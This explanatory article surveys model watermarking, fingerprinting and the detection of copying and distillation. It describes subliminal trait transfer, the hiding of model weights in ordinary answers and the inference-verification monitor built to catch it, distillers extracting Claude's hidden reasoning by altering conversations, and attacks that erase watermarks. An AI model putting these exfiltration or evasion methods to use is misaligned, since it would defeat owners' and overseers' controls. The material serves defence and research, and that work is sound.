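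An owner with many documents can combine traps. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 means that planted sentences score on average about 0.95 standard deviations away from unseen ones. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a single trap would expose only about 2% of the models trained on it, while the average score of 25 independent traps would expose about 95%. But each of the 25 documents would need its own sentence repeated 1,000 times, which is feasible for a website that can hide the text but impractical for a novel.

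*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes planting plausible passages about something that doesn't exist and its invented attributes. Filters that look for repeated or garbled text are less likely to remove these passages. In the paper's experiments, models memorised the invented facts better when the passages were longer, more numerous and more varied in the attributes they described. As with trap streets, other people may repeat a believable invention, and a model can then learn it without seeing the owner's text.

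### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The marks described so far are deliberate. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also inherit a trait that doesn't appear in its training data. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) outlines the procedure. The researchers give a teacher some trait, such as a love of cats, and have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. They fine-tune a student on those answers and then ask it about animals. The student names cats more often than it did before, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

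Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that a shared start matters because the link between cats and particular numbers is an accident of the weights, unrelated to meaning. On their account, only a student with the same accidental links can trace the numbers back to cats. In support, they added random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, which gave both the same extra accidental links. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another.

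If a trait could pass only between models with a common ancestor, finding it in a student would show both that the student trained on the teacher's answers and that the two models were related. But the test would miss a rival who trained an unrelated model on the answers, which is probably the case the owner of a commercial model cares about most.

Newer results show that a trait can sometimes pass between models that don't share a start. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of small models with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students named the favoured animal more often than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students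 did, typically by 0.8 points. Transfer even occurred between models with different architectures. Finding the trait therefore doesn't prove a shared start, and a model may lack the trait even if it was trained on the teacher's answers.

It is also uncertain whether the effect would survive in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared when they trained only a small add-on to the weights, a method called LoRA, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they saw the effect in a small model with all its weights trained. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the standing instructions given to the student. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in its training but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.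 An owner who queries a suspect model usually doesn't know what instructions it was trained with.

A more basic obstacle is that the owner has no control group. Tang and colleagues could detect a difference of one percentage point because they had trained matching students without the trait. The owner has only the suspect model, and many models favor cats for reasons unrelated to copying.

### How an innocent developer can inherit a mark

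All of these tests measure whether a teacher's answers, or an owner's text, were in a student's training data, but not how they got there. Sander and colleagues point out that developers often train on text that other models wrote, and that this can be unintentional, for instance when crowd workers use ChatGPT for tasks they are supposed to do themselves.

Suppose a developer pays workers to write 100,000 answers, and they secretly take 1,000 of them (1%) from a watermarked chatbot. If the chatbot's owner kept a record of those answers, the results above suggest that the test could put the chance of a coincidence below 10⁻¹⁰. The finding would be correct, because the model did train on the chatbot's answers, but the developer didn't knowingly copy anything. Subliminal traits are even harder to avoid, since the developer could read every line of the data and see only numbers.

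A model calling itself by another model's name is even weaker evidence of copying. People post conversations with chatbots online that include the chatbots' names, and a model trained on enough of them may give one of those names when asked what it is. Distillation could produce the same answer, so the name alone is not enough to identify the cause.

The owner can narrow down how the answers reached the model. If the test gives a much stronger result on the answers sent to one customer than on everyone else's, the training text probably passed through that customer's account. Giving each customer a different watermark key would serve the same purpose, as tracing codes do for films, and records of unusual account traffic could provide further evidence. But the customer may have published or sold the answers, and the owner may never have dealt with the developer who trained on them.

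Someone could also plant the evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* warns that an attacker can imitate a model's watermark in harmful text to damage the owner's reputation. Framing a developer for copying would be simpler, because the attacker could buy genuine watermarked answers and post them on websites where the developer collects training text.

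## Detecting an attempt to copy while it happens

A mark is useful only once a copy exists and the owner has found it. An owner who catches the copying in progress may be able to stop it, and also gets evidence missing from a finished copy, such as when the copying happened and which account was used. Ordinary computers record copying poorly, so the owner has to add something that makes it visible.

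### Decoys

The cheapest addition is a *canary token*, which is a file, password or web address that has no legitimate use and alerts the owner when somebody uses it. The parcel firm could save a file called "server passwords" next to its pricing program, containing a working login for an empty account. No employee needs that login, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The firm could also leave a document that links to an image on its own server, at an address that appears nowhere else. When someone opens the document, their software may fetch the image, and the server records the request.

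The alarm gives the firm the time of the request, the internet address it came from, and the decoy that set off the alarm. If the firm put a different login on each machine or gave a different one to each contractor, the login also shows where the copier found it, much as a tracing code does. The internet address is weaker evidence, because a copier can connect through a rented server or through another victim's computer.

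Decoys can also raise false alarms, because virus scanners, backup programs and curious employees open files. A decoy login causes fewer false alarms than a decoy document, since a scanner that reads a password rarely tries it. In either case, the alarm shows only that someone opened or used the decoy, and the firm has to infer that they also copied the program.

How often decoy files expose a copier depends on how the copier chooses files. Suppose 4 of the 200 files on a server are decoys, and an intruder takes 50 files at random and opens them all. The chance that at least one is a decoy is about 69%. An intruder who takes and opens everything will trigger the alarm, but one who knows which file they want will take only that file and not trigger it.

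A model file can also raise an alarm by itself. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used for AI models, can include instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file. An owner could add an instruction to contact their server, so that a stolen file would report the time and place of its first use. But attackers can use the same feature to hide malicious code, so many developers have moved to formats such as safetensors, which store the weights without any instructions to run and so can't send an alert. Even with pickle, a copier can load the model on a computer with no internet connection, or extract the weights without running the instructions. The absence of an alarm is therefore poor evidence that nobody has copied the model.

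### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who already controls the server that runs a model does not need to open decoys, but still has to get the model's weights, a very large file, out of the building. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an intruder who hides the weights in the model's answers. An accomplice poses as a customer, asks ordinary questions and decodes the replies. For example, where the model could just as well write "big" or "large", the choice can carry one bit of the weights. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called *steganography*.

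The defence relies on the way models make random choices. Their software generates the random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, so the same model with the same question and seed should give nearly the same answer again. The check works as follows:

1. A logging system that the intruder can't alter records every question and answer, together with the seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
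3. It runs each question and answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the model's probabilities for every position in the answer.
4. It uses the seed to work out which token the model should have chosen at each position, and compares this with the token that was sent.
5. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much.

The server uses the text that was actually sent as the context for each position, so one difference doesn't distort the rest of the comparison. A single pass also takes much less computing time than generating the answer again.

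Small differences are normal because computers round numbers differently depending on how many requests they are handling. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 50%, "blue" 30% and "green" 20%. One common method lines these up between 0 and 1, so that "red" covers the range up to 0.5, "blue" the range from 0.5 to 0.8, and "green" the rest. If the seed produces 0.499, the model should write "red". But a rounding difference could move the first boundary to 0.498, and the model would then write "blue". The verification server should therefore accept either word and reject "green". If the seed had produced 0.3, the server should accept only "red". Rinberg and colleagues used a different method of choosing tokens in their experiments, but they judged rounding differences on the same principle.

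This limits how much an intruder can send. If the server accepts A different tokens at some position, the choice between them conveys at most log₂ A bits. That is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two, and 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. With two acceptable tokens at each of these positions, an answer could carry about 0.02 bits per token on average, about 0.1% of what an unchecked answer could.

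Rinberg and colleagues report a limit that is looser than this simplified calculation suggests, but still strict. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model with 30 billion parameters, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the channel. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. In practice a thief would probably be slower, since the calculation assumes perfect use of every available choice. But the experiments used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, while an accomplice would choose the questions. The researchers acknowledge that some questions may leave the model more choices than these did.

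### False alarms and excluded attacks

In the tests on the Qwen model, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens looked as suspicious as a token could. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check of how highly the model had ranked the token. If the token was among the top eight candidates, they classed it as suspicious instead of dangerous, because a choice among eight tokens can carry at most three bits.

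Rinberg and colleagues give the remaining false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1%) in their abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in their introduction. The difference matters because the check classifies one token at a time. If the errors were independent, a rate of 1% would put at least one false alarm in about 99% of honest 500-token answers, compared with about 5% at a rate of 0.01%. At either rate, one flagged token would not justify accusing anyone, so the owner has to combine evidence from many tokens. They leave the method to each company, because an intruder might spread the data over many customers or concentrate it in the answers from one machine.

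The owner doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of them contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of those, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100 of them. The intruder must not be able to predict the sample, or they could hide data only in answers that nobody will check.

A software fault can produce the same discrepancies as a theft. Rinberg and colleagues count this as an advantage because the system also finds bugs. They recommend treating a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent. Investigators can then use the logs to identify which machine produced the answer and which account received it. The account may belong to the accomplice, possibly under a false name.

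The scheme can't detect a model revealing its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the trusted copy would give the same answer. It can't detect distillation either, because the copier trains on genuine answers, which also match the trusted copy's. It assumes that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, such as through a developer's laptop, and can't interfere with the logs, the seeds or the verification server. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights first could cut a theft from months to days, so there may be less time to detect one than the model's uncompressed size suggests.

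### Recognising distillation from the requests

Distillation requires no break-in, so a model's owner has to recognise it from what customers ask. The best-known accusations come from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

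| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests sought | What linked them to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship | Request metadata, traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision and the use of tools and computers; later, Claude's reasoning | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
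| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

A single request from someone copying a model might look harmless, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning behind each conclusion. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It also looked for tasks that are especially useful for training, such as grading answers against a list of criteria. These patterns suggest that someone is collecting training data, but they don't show which laboratory is responsible. Some also have innocent explanations, since a company testing Claude on a large set of similar problems would send repetitive requests too.

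A second set of clues connected the accounts to one another. The accounts alleged to be DeepSeek's shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, as if one operator were spreading the work among them. Such links help establish the size of a campaign, but they don't identify the operator.

Anthropic attributed the activity to particular laboratories using internet addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Metadata that points to a particular employee is strong evidence of a connection to the laboratory, if Anthropic has read it correctly, because an employee's private use of Claude would hardly account for millions of coordinated requests. Timing is weaker evidence, because several companies may be preparing similar products in the same months. When Anthropic released a new model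 during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A distiller would want the best available teacher model, but ordinary customers also switch to better models.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. It published its conclusions and a description of the signals but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't repeat the matching. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns at around the same time. Their reports make it more plausible that distillation is common, but all three companies are accusing competitors, and evidence about ChatGPT can't confirm who was behind a particular Claude account.

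### Resellers and forwarded requests

Fraudulent accounts alone don't show that someone is distilling a model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so people there who want to use it for ordinary work may turn to resellers. The Korean newspaper column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026) relays a report that six of roughly thirty tenants in a Beijing office building sold access to Claude and other American models.

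These services also help distillers avoid detection. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. An account in such a network may therefore carry requests from both a laboratory and a student seeking essay help, and may be registered under a name that belongs to neither.

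By September the accusations covered seven laboratories and many more exchanges. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges, made through over 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July. The campaign peaked at almost three million exchanges a day. Every request included a fixed instruction that made Claude reveal its reasoning before the final answer, and Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. An identical instruction in millions of requests is a clear sign of automated collection, and is much easier to spot than similar questions in different words.

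Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same period, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 3.4 million to Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Together with Alibaba's, these come to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, so distillation itself may not have grown twelvefold.

Moonshot's alleged method was harder to recognise from the requests. Infobae reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded questions from users of its own Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's replies. Anthropic counted about 300,000 such questions in ten days, sent through 5,380 accounts. Real users wrote them for their own purposes, so the questions wouldn't necessarily have the repetitive pattern that exposed the earlier campaigns. These users didn't know Claude would answer, so identifying them wouldn't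 identify the copier.

### Replies and outside assessments

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's allegations in October. Alibaba has said that certain US claims had "no basis in fact or law", but eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* makes clear that the company was disputing its designation as a "Chinese military company", so the statement is not a denial of distillation.

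TechInformed quotes Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who calls the line between legitimate use and exploitation "often blurry" because distillation is standard practice in the industry. It also reports that Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, thinks Anthropic's February announcement may have been meant to strengthen the case against selling advanced chips to Chinese companies. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argued for them in the announcement. If that was a motive, it is a reason to seek independent confirmation of the accusations, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

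*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms. The training can be identical in both cases, but they differ in whether the developer gave permission and how the copier obtained the answers.

It is also uncertain how much the laboratories gained. Anthropic claims that their rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models. But Brown and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that models distilled through queries alone typically perform much worse than the original. The number of exchanges doesn't settle the question either. DeepSeek's 150,000 in February is fewer than the 200,000 answers Pan and colleagues used to train their small student models, while 151 million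 could be a substantial part of a large model's later training. Measuring the gain would require training otherwise identical models with and without Claude's answers, and only the laboratories have the data to do that.

The value of the answers also depends on whether they included Claude's reasoning. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued in a commentary that distillers received essentially the same kind of output as any customer, and that there was no evidence they could get full private reasoning. Anthropic claimed in its September report that Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did extract reasoning. If so, LawAI's premise no longer holds for these campaigns, though the claim rests on Anthropic's own investigation.

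### Anthropic's countermeasures

Most of the new defences Anthropic announced in October 2026 protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Software that uses Claude through Anthropic's programming interface receives this reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next message, so Claude can continue where it left off. Distillers had found that altering earlier parts of the conversation could make Claude reveal the encrypted reasoning.

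Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes two restrictions. The first requires the software to return the reasoning with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning dropped. This restriction applies to everyone using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For four other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts.

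The second restriction covers a slightly different group of models. It allows only the account that created the encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, to use it in a conversation. Distillers can therefore no longer collect reasoning with one account and continue with another after Anthropic bans the first. The rule also protects customers' privacy if someone leaks a transcript.

The other defences act on the requests. A two-stage classifier blocks requests that look like attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes in under two hours, and set lower usage limits for people who keep trying. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. One laboratory had tested 12,000 requests,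 each with a different trick. If a classifier missed one trick in a thousand, about 12 would have worked, and the laboratory could have reused them on a large scale.

### What the reported rates measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports, based on what it calls early evidence, that the data harvested by distillers fell by around 90 to 99%. In the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says more precisely that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The percentage therefore measures the drop in extracted reasoning, not the share of attempts blocked or distillers caught, and a distiller who trains only on Claude's final answers may not affect it at all.

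Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to take 1,000 units of reasoning, all by methods Anthropic could see. If they now take 10 units by those methods and 90 by a method it hasn't noticed, Anthropic would measure a 99% fall when the real fall was 90%. Distillers may also have moved elsewhere, as Anthropic acknowledges that they divide their traffic among its own service, other companies' cloud platforms and other AI developers. It expects the contest to continue and says it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

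The other figure is a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which CNN Chile describes as the share of legitimate requests that the filters block. This rate alone doesn't show what share of blocked users are distillers, since that also depends on how common distillation is. The rate is also per request, so the chance of being wrongly blocked at least once grows with use. An automated coding tool might send 500 requests in one session, and if errors were independent and occurred at the full 0.1%, about 39% of such sessions would include at least one wrongly blocked request. Real errors are probably less evenly spread, with most customers seeing none and people whose work resembles distillation seeing many. No independent tester has confirmed either figure.

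### Costs to legitimate users

The restriction on edited conversations affects ordinary software. Some programs shorten a long conversation by summarising its earlier parts, and others add reminders or change the available tools partway through. Developers may have to rewrite these programs, though Anthropic offers replacements for the most common uses. Developers can also have the affected reasoning dropped, but Claude then has to work without it and may produce many more output tokens, which the customer pays for. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic itself turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

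AI researchers may be especially likely to trigger the filters. A doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology says that Anthropic moved him to an older model, ended his sessions and blocked his work on training language models. He says that an openly available model generated the training examples, and Claude only submitted the jobs and analysed the results. The Russian article *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026) has a headline about mass blocking of paying users, but it reports only his case, and Anthropic had not commented. If his description is accurate, the filters misclassified research on another model as copying of Claude.

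### Buying the answers from someone else

A laboratory can also avoid the filters by buying users' transcripts from resellers instead of contacting Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an automated summary of a news report, lists this among the methods Anthropic described. The summary is weak evidence that it happened, but the method is simple, because a reseller that passes on customers' questions and Claude's replies can keep a copy of both.

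The requests in such transcripts come from people doing ordinary work at an ordinary pace, so nothing about them suggests distillation. The internet address and payment details lead to the reseller. The rule that ties reasoning to one account would keep the buyer from using any encrypted reasoning in the transcripts, but the final answers are plain text that anyone can train on. Anthropic could still learn of the sale from a leak or an informant. Otherwise, the evidence would have to come from the finished model, and it would exist only if Claude's answers had carried a watermark strong enough to survive the training.

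## Limits common to all marks

Better design can fix some weaknesses of marks, but others affect marks of every kind. Even a watermark that survives distillation helps only an owner who finds the copied model and can test it. Copiers can also remove marks, dishonest accusers can claim marks they never planted, and third parties can plant real marks in systems that aren't copies.

### Copies that stay private

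A copy that anyone can use is easy to test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, note that a judge can query a suspect model with only a customer's access and without the operator's knowledge. If the copier keeps the model private, the owner cannot query it.

Suppose that in any month there is a chance q that the owner tests the copy, and that a test detects the mark with probability d. After t months, the chance of exposure is

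P = d(1 − (1 − q)ᵗ).

The factor d stays outside the bracket because repeating the test doesn't help if the copier has removed the mark. The table uses invented values of q to show the chance of exposure within a year:

| How the copier uses the copy | Monthly chance of a test | Exposure if d = 90% | Exposure if d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers it to the public | 10% | 65% | 72% |
| Sells it to a few chosen customers | 1% | 10% | 11% |
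| Keeps it private | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Perfecting the mark adds seven percentage points in the first case and a tenth of a point in the last. Exposing a private copy depends almost entirely on whether someone gets to test it.

Some copiers keep the copy private but release what they make with it. If a company runs a stolen model internally but publishes what the model writes, the owner can look for a watermark in the published text, but can't ask the model the secret questions that would reveal a fingerprint. A copier might also use a private copy to train a second model and sell only that one. The owner would then need a mark that passes from one model to the next.

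A mark that only forces a rival to keep its copy private still protects the owner's sales, because a copy that can't be shown to anyone loses much of its commercial value. This doesn't help against an intelligence service, or against a company that wants the model for its own engineers. In those cases the owner has to rely on measures that don't require finding the copy, such as hardware that keeps the weights encrypted, or on an employee who reports the copying.

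### How obfuscation can erase a program's mark

Obfuscation can undermine a mark, even though it seems a natural way to protect one, since a copier who can't understand a program shouldn't be able to find the mark in it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues showed this in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), a revision of a 2001 paper, for marks that leave a program's behaviour completely unchanged. They assumed that the owner's test almost never finds a mark in a program the owner didn't mark.

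Their argument uses an *indistinguishability obfuscator*. Given two programs of the same length that compute the same function, it produces two scrambled programs that nobody can efficiently tell apart. Suppose that a copier has one:

1. The copier obfuscates the marked program.
2. Imagine that someone also obfuscates the original, unmarked program, after padding it to the same length. The two inputs compute the same function, so nobody can tell the two results apart.
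3. The owner's test finds no mark in the second result, because it started from an unmarked program.
4. If the test still found the mark in the first result, the test itself would tell the two apart, which step 2 rules out. The mark must therefore have gone.

The copier can remove the mark without knowing where it was or how it worked. The argument rules out even a weak mark that only has to survive each method of removal occasionally.

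Barak and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't depend on such obfuscators. The proof uses programs whose unmarked original anyone can recover from any working version. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the same idea underlies the proof that universal quantum copy protection is impossible. Barak and colleagues' programs are contrived, so their result rules out a scheme that can mark every program but gives little evidence about whether any particular useful program can be marked.

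Neither proof covers marks that change what the program does. The parcel program's extra penny is such a mark, and an obfuscator preserves all of the program's outputs, including the wrong price. Barak and colleagues suggest that obfuscation would then help the owner, who could change the output for one random input and use the obfuscator to hide the change.

### Marks that provably survive

In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (2016), Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues obtained the first positive results by allowing the marked program to differ from the original on a negligible share of inputs. They showed how to mark certain *pseudorandom functions*, which many encryption systems use as components. These functions use a secret key to turn each input into an output that looks random to anyone without the key. The proof covers any efficient method of removing the mark, whereas earlier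 schemes had to restrict what the copier could do to the program.

Outputs that look random help protect the mark. If a copier can't distinguish the altered outputs from the rest, they don't know which ones to correct, and changing outputs blindly ruins the program. In the parcel tariff, by contrast, a single wrong price is easy to spot once someone works out the formula. Cohen and colleagues built their scheme with indistinguishability obfuscation, which also erases a mark when the marked program has to behave exactly like the original.

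A later scheme, described by Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis in *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions*, relies on more conventional cryptographic assumptions. But according to Liu and Zhandry's *Composability in Watermarking Schemes*, provably secure marks still seem limited to cryptographic operations, such as computing pseudorandom functions, signing messages and decrypting them. These results don't extend to a pricing program, which is learnable, or to neural networks. An owner of either has to rely on experiments, which can only show that a mark survives the attacks somebody has tried.

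### Removing watermarks from answers

A watermark in a model's answers raises a different question, because the copier has only the text and doesn't need to preserve any program. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the answer significantly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

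- The attacker can judge whether one answer to a prompt is at least as good as another.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to any other.

The attacker keeps changes that preserve quality and discards the rest. After enough changes, the text barely depends on the original. The owner can't have marked most of the good answers, because a test that flagged most good answers would constantly flag the work of people who had never used the model. Suppose there are a million good answers and the owner's key marks 1,000 of them. If an attacker starts from a marked answer and keeps making changes until all million are equally likely, the chance of ending on a marked one is 0.1%, the same as the test's false-positive rate.

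The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or even which scheme was used. They also don't need to preserve the meaning. If the watermarked answer is an essay, another essay that would get the same grade is good enough. The same is true for a copier collecting training data, who needs the answers to be good.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack against three watermarks, on news articles completed by Llama 2. The usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate is a z-score of 1.645.

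| Watermark | z-score before | z-score after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list that depends on earlier words | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| One fixed green list | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| Secret random numbers that guide the choice of words | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

In the last column, −1 means that the GPT-4 judge always strongly preferred the original text, and +1 means that it always strongly preferred the altered one. The average loss of quality was small, but that average includes only texts on which the attack succeeded.

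A z-score of 1.63 is too low to accuse a student over one essay, but it is still some evidence. If the scores of separate texts were independent, 15 texts altered this way would together give about as much evidence as one untouched text did for the first watermark, and 32 would for the second. An owner investigating a company that has published thousands of texts could therefore still have a case. The attacker can respond by making more changes, which under the theorem's assumptions would eventually remove the remaining trace.

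The two assumptions deserve different amounts of confidence. A copier can probably judge a news article or a short essay, but a weaker model may not recognise a subtle mistake in a long mathematical proof. Zhang and colleagues answer that the watermarked model can judge its own answers, since checking work is usually easier than producing it. They expect this assumption to become easier to satisfy as models improve. The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a prescribed format, but such an answer can't carry a watermark either.

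The theorem doesn't cover marks in a model's weights or *weak* watermarks, which are only meant to survive specified changes, such as copying and pasting or replacing a few words. Weak watermarks can still catch people who don't bother to alter the text, and they make large-scale copying more work because the copier has to process every answer. Zhang and colleagues mention keeping AI-generated text out of training data as one use. Finding a weak watermark can be good evidence that text came from the model, but not finding one is poor evidence that it didn't.

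### Claiming a model that someone else built

A test may be easy to abuse even if it is hard to evade. Liu and colleagues studied disputes in which an *accuser* gives a judge a set of inputs and unusual answers, and claims that a suspect's model produces those answers because it is a copy of the accuser's. The judge checks that both models produce enough of the answers and that the accuser committed to the evidence before the suspect registered a model.

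An honest owner chooses inputs and then trains the model to answer them oddly, but a dishonest accuser can choose inputs that also fool other people's models. Image classifiers are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, images with small alterations that cause a wrong label. These often *transfer*, meaning that an image made to fool one classifier also fools others trained separately for the same task. The accuser prepares transferable images and records the wrong labels as a mark. When somebody else later releases a classifier for that task, it makes many of the same mistakes and appears to be a copy.

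The accuser can prepare the evidence without seeing the suspect's model, even before it exists. They only need data similar to what the suspect will train on. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes, found that all follow this general procedure, and attacked six of them.

The result depends on how many matching answers the judge requires. A strict judge could make several copies of a model and set the threshold at the lowest score among them. A more moderate judge could set it halfway between that score and the highest score among unrelated models. The table shows one experiment, in which the two models classified small photographs into ten categories but had different designs and shared no training images.

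| Evidence the scheme uses | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images with wrong labels (Adi and colleagues) | 29% | 48% | 94% |
| Images with a small added pattern (EWE) | 33% | 64% | 69% |
| Altered images that look ordinary | 62% | 100% | 94% |
| Wrong labels returned to some customers (DAWN) | 39% | 76% | 69% |
| Inputs that should fool only the model and its copies | 58% | 87% | 94% |
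| Signs of shared training data (Dataset Inference) | 81% | 73% | 100% |

The last row uses a different measure, a scaled statistical effect. Its strict threshold is lower because that scheme gives high scores to innocent models.

All six false claims succeeded at the moderate threshold, and four succeeded at the strict one. In this experiment, DAWN and the scheme with ordinary-looking images both resisted at the strict threshold, although Liu and colleagues say that only the latter did. They also made false claims against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, without knowing its design or training data. About 68% of the prepared face images produced the claimed answers under five of the schemes, and the sixth gave an effect of nearly 100%. All six results exceeded the strict thresholds.

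Preparing the images took under 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train a few helper models. The accuser's own model could also be less accurate than the one being claimed. In the photograph test, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86%.

The experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how well the attack would work on large language models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on rare or private data may be safer because the accuser can't imitate the data. *FIT-Print* (2025) also reports successful false claims against three newer methods that compare how two models behave. As a remedy, it proposes targeted fingerprints, which require the suspect model to match a result the owner fixed in advance.

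### Dated commitments

The usual defence against false claims is a dated commitment. The owner publishes a short code that commits them to a specific model and mark without revealing either, and a trusted service or a blockchain records the date. In a dispute, the owner reveals the model and mark, and the judge checks that they match the code.

A dated commitment settles a common dispute, in which both the owner and the thief can pass the judge's test. The thief can do so by adding their own mark to the stolen model, or by finding inputs that already produce odd answers and presenting those as a mark. Either way, the thief needs the finished model, so an owner who made a commitment before anyone else had access to it has the earlier date.

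A registration date doesn't prevent a false claim by someone who prepares transferable images in advance, because their commitment is older than the suspect's model. The date also shows only that someone had a model on that day, not that they built it. An employee who took the model before its release could register it before the developer did.

Few owners seem to use dated commitments, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that had one. Without dates, a false claim is even easier to make, because the accuser can query the finished model and create evidence that doesn't transfer to other models, which would make it look more convincing.

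### Trusted judges

A judge can also test the evidence by training several models unrelated to the accuser's and running the disputed inputs on them. If those models also appear to be copies, the judge rejects the claim. This works against transferable images because the property that makes the suspect look like a copy does the same for every other model.

In their slides on the same research, *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues consider the cost acceptable because disputes are rare and the judge can reuse the models. Training even one more large language model would be extremely expensive, but a judge could use other developers' models if confident that they were unrelated. An accuser might also submit many claims to learn how the judge's models behave, then build evidence that avoids incriminating them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend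 limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

Alternatively, the judge could choose the inputs and answers so that the accuser can't rig them. But the owner would then have to involve the judge every time they marked a model, even though most models never end up in a dispute. This is also impossible for some schemes, such as DAWN, which builds its evidence from questions that customers happen to send. The judge could ask customers to sign their questions, but an accuser could recruit a customer to sign rigged ones.

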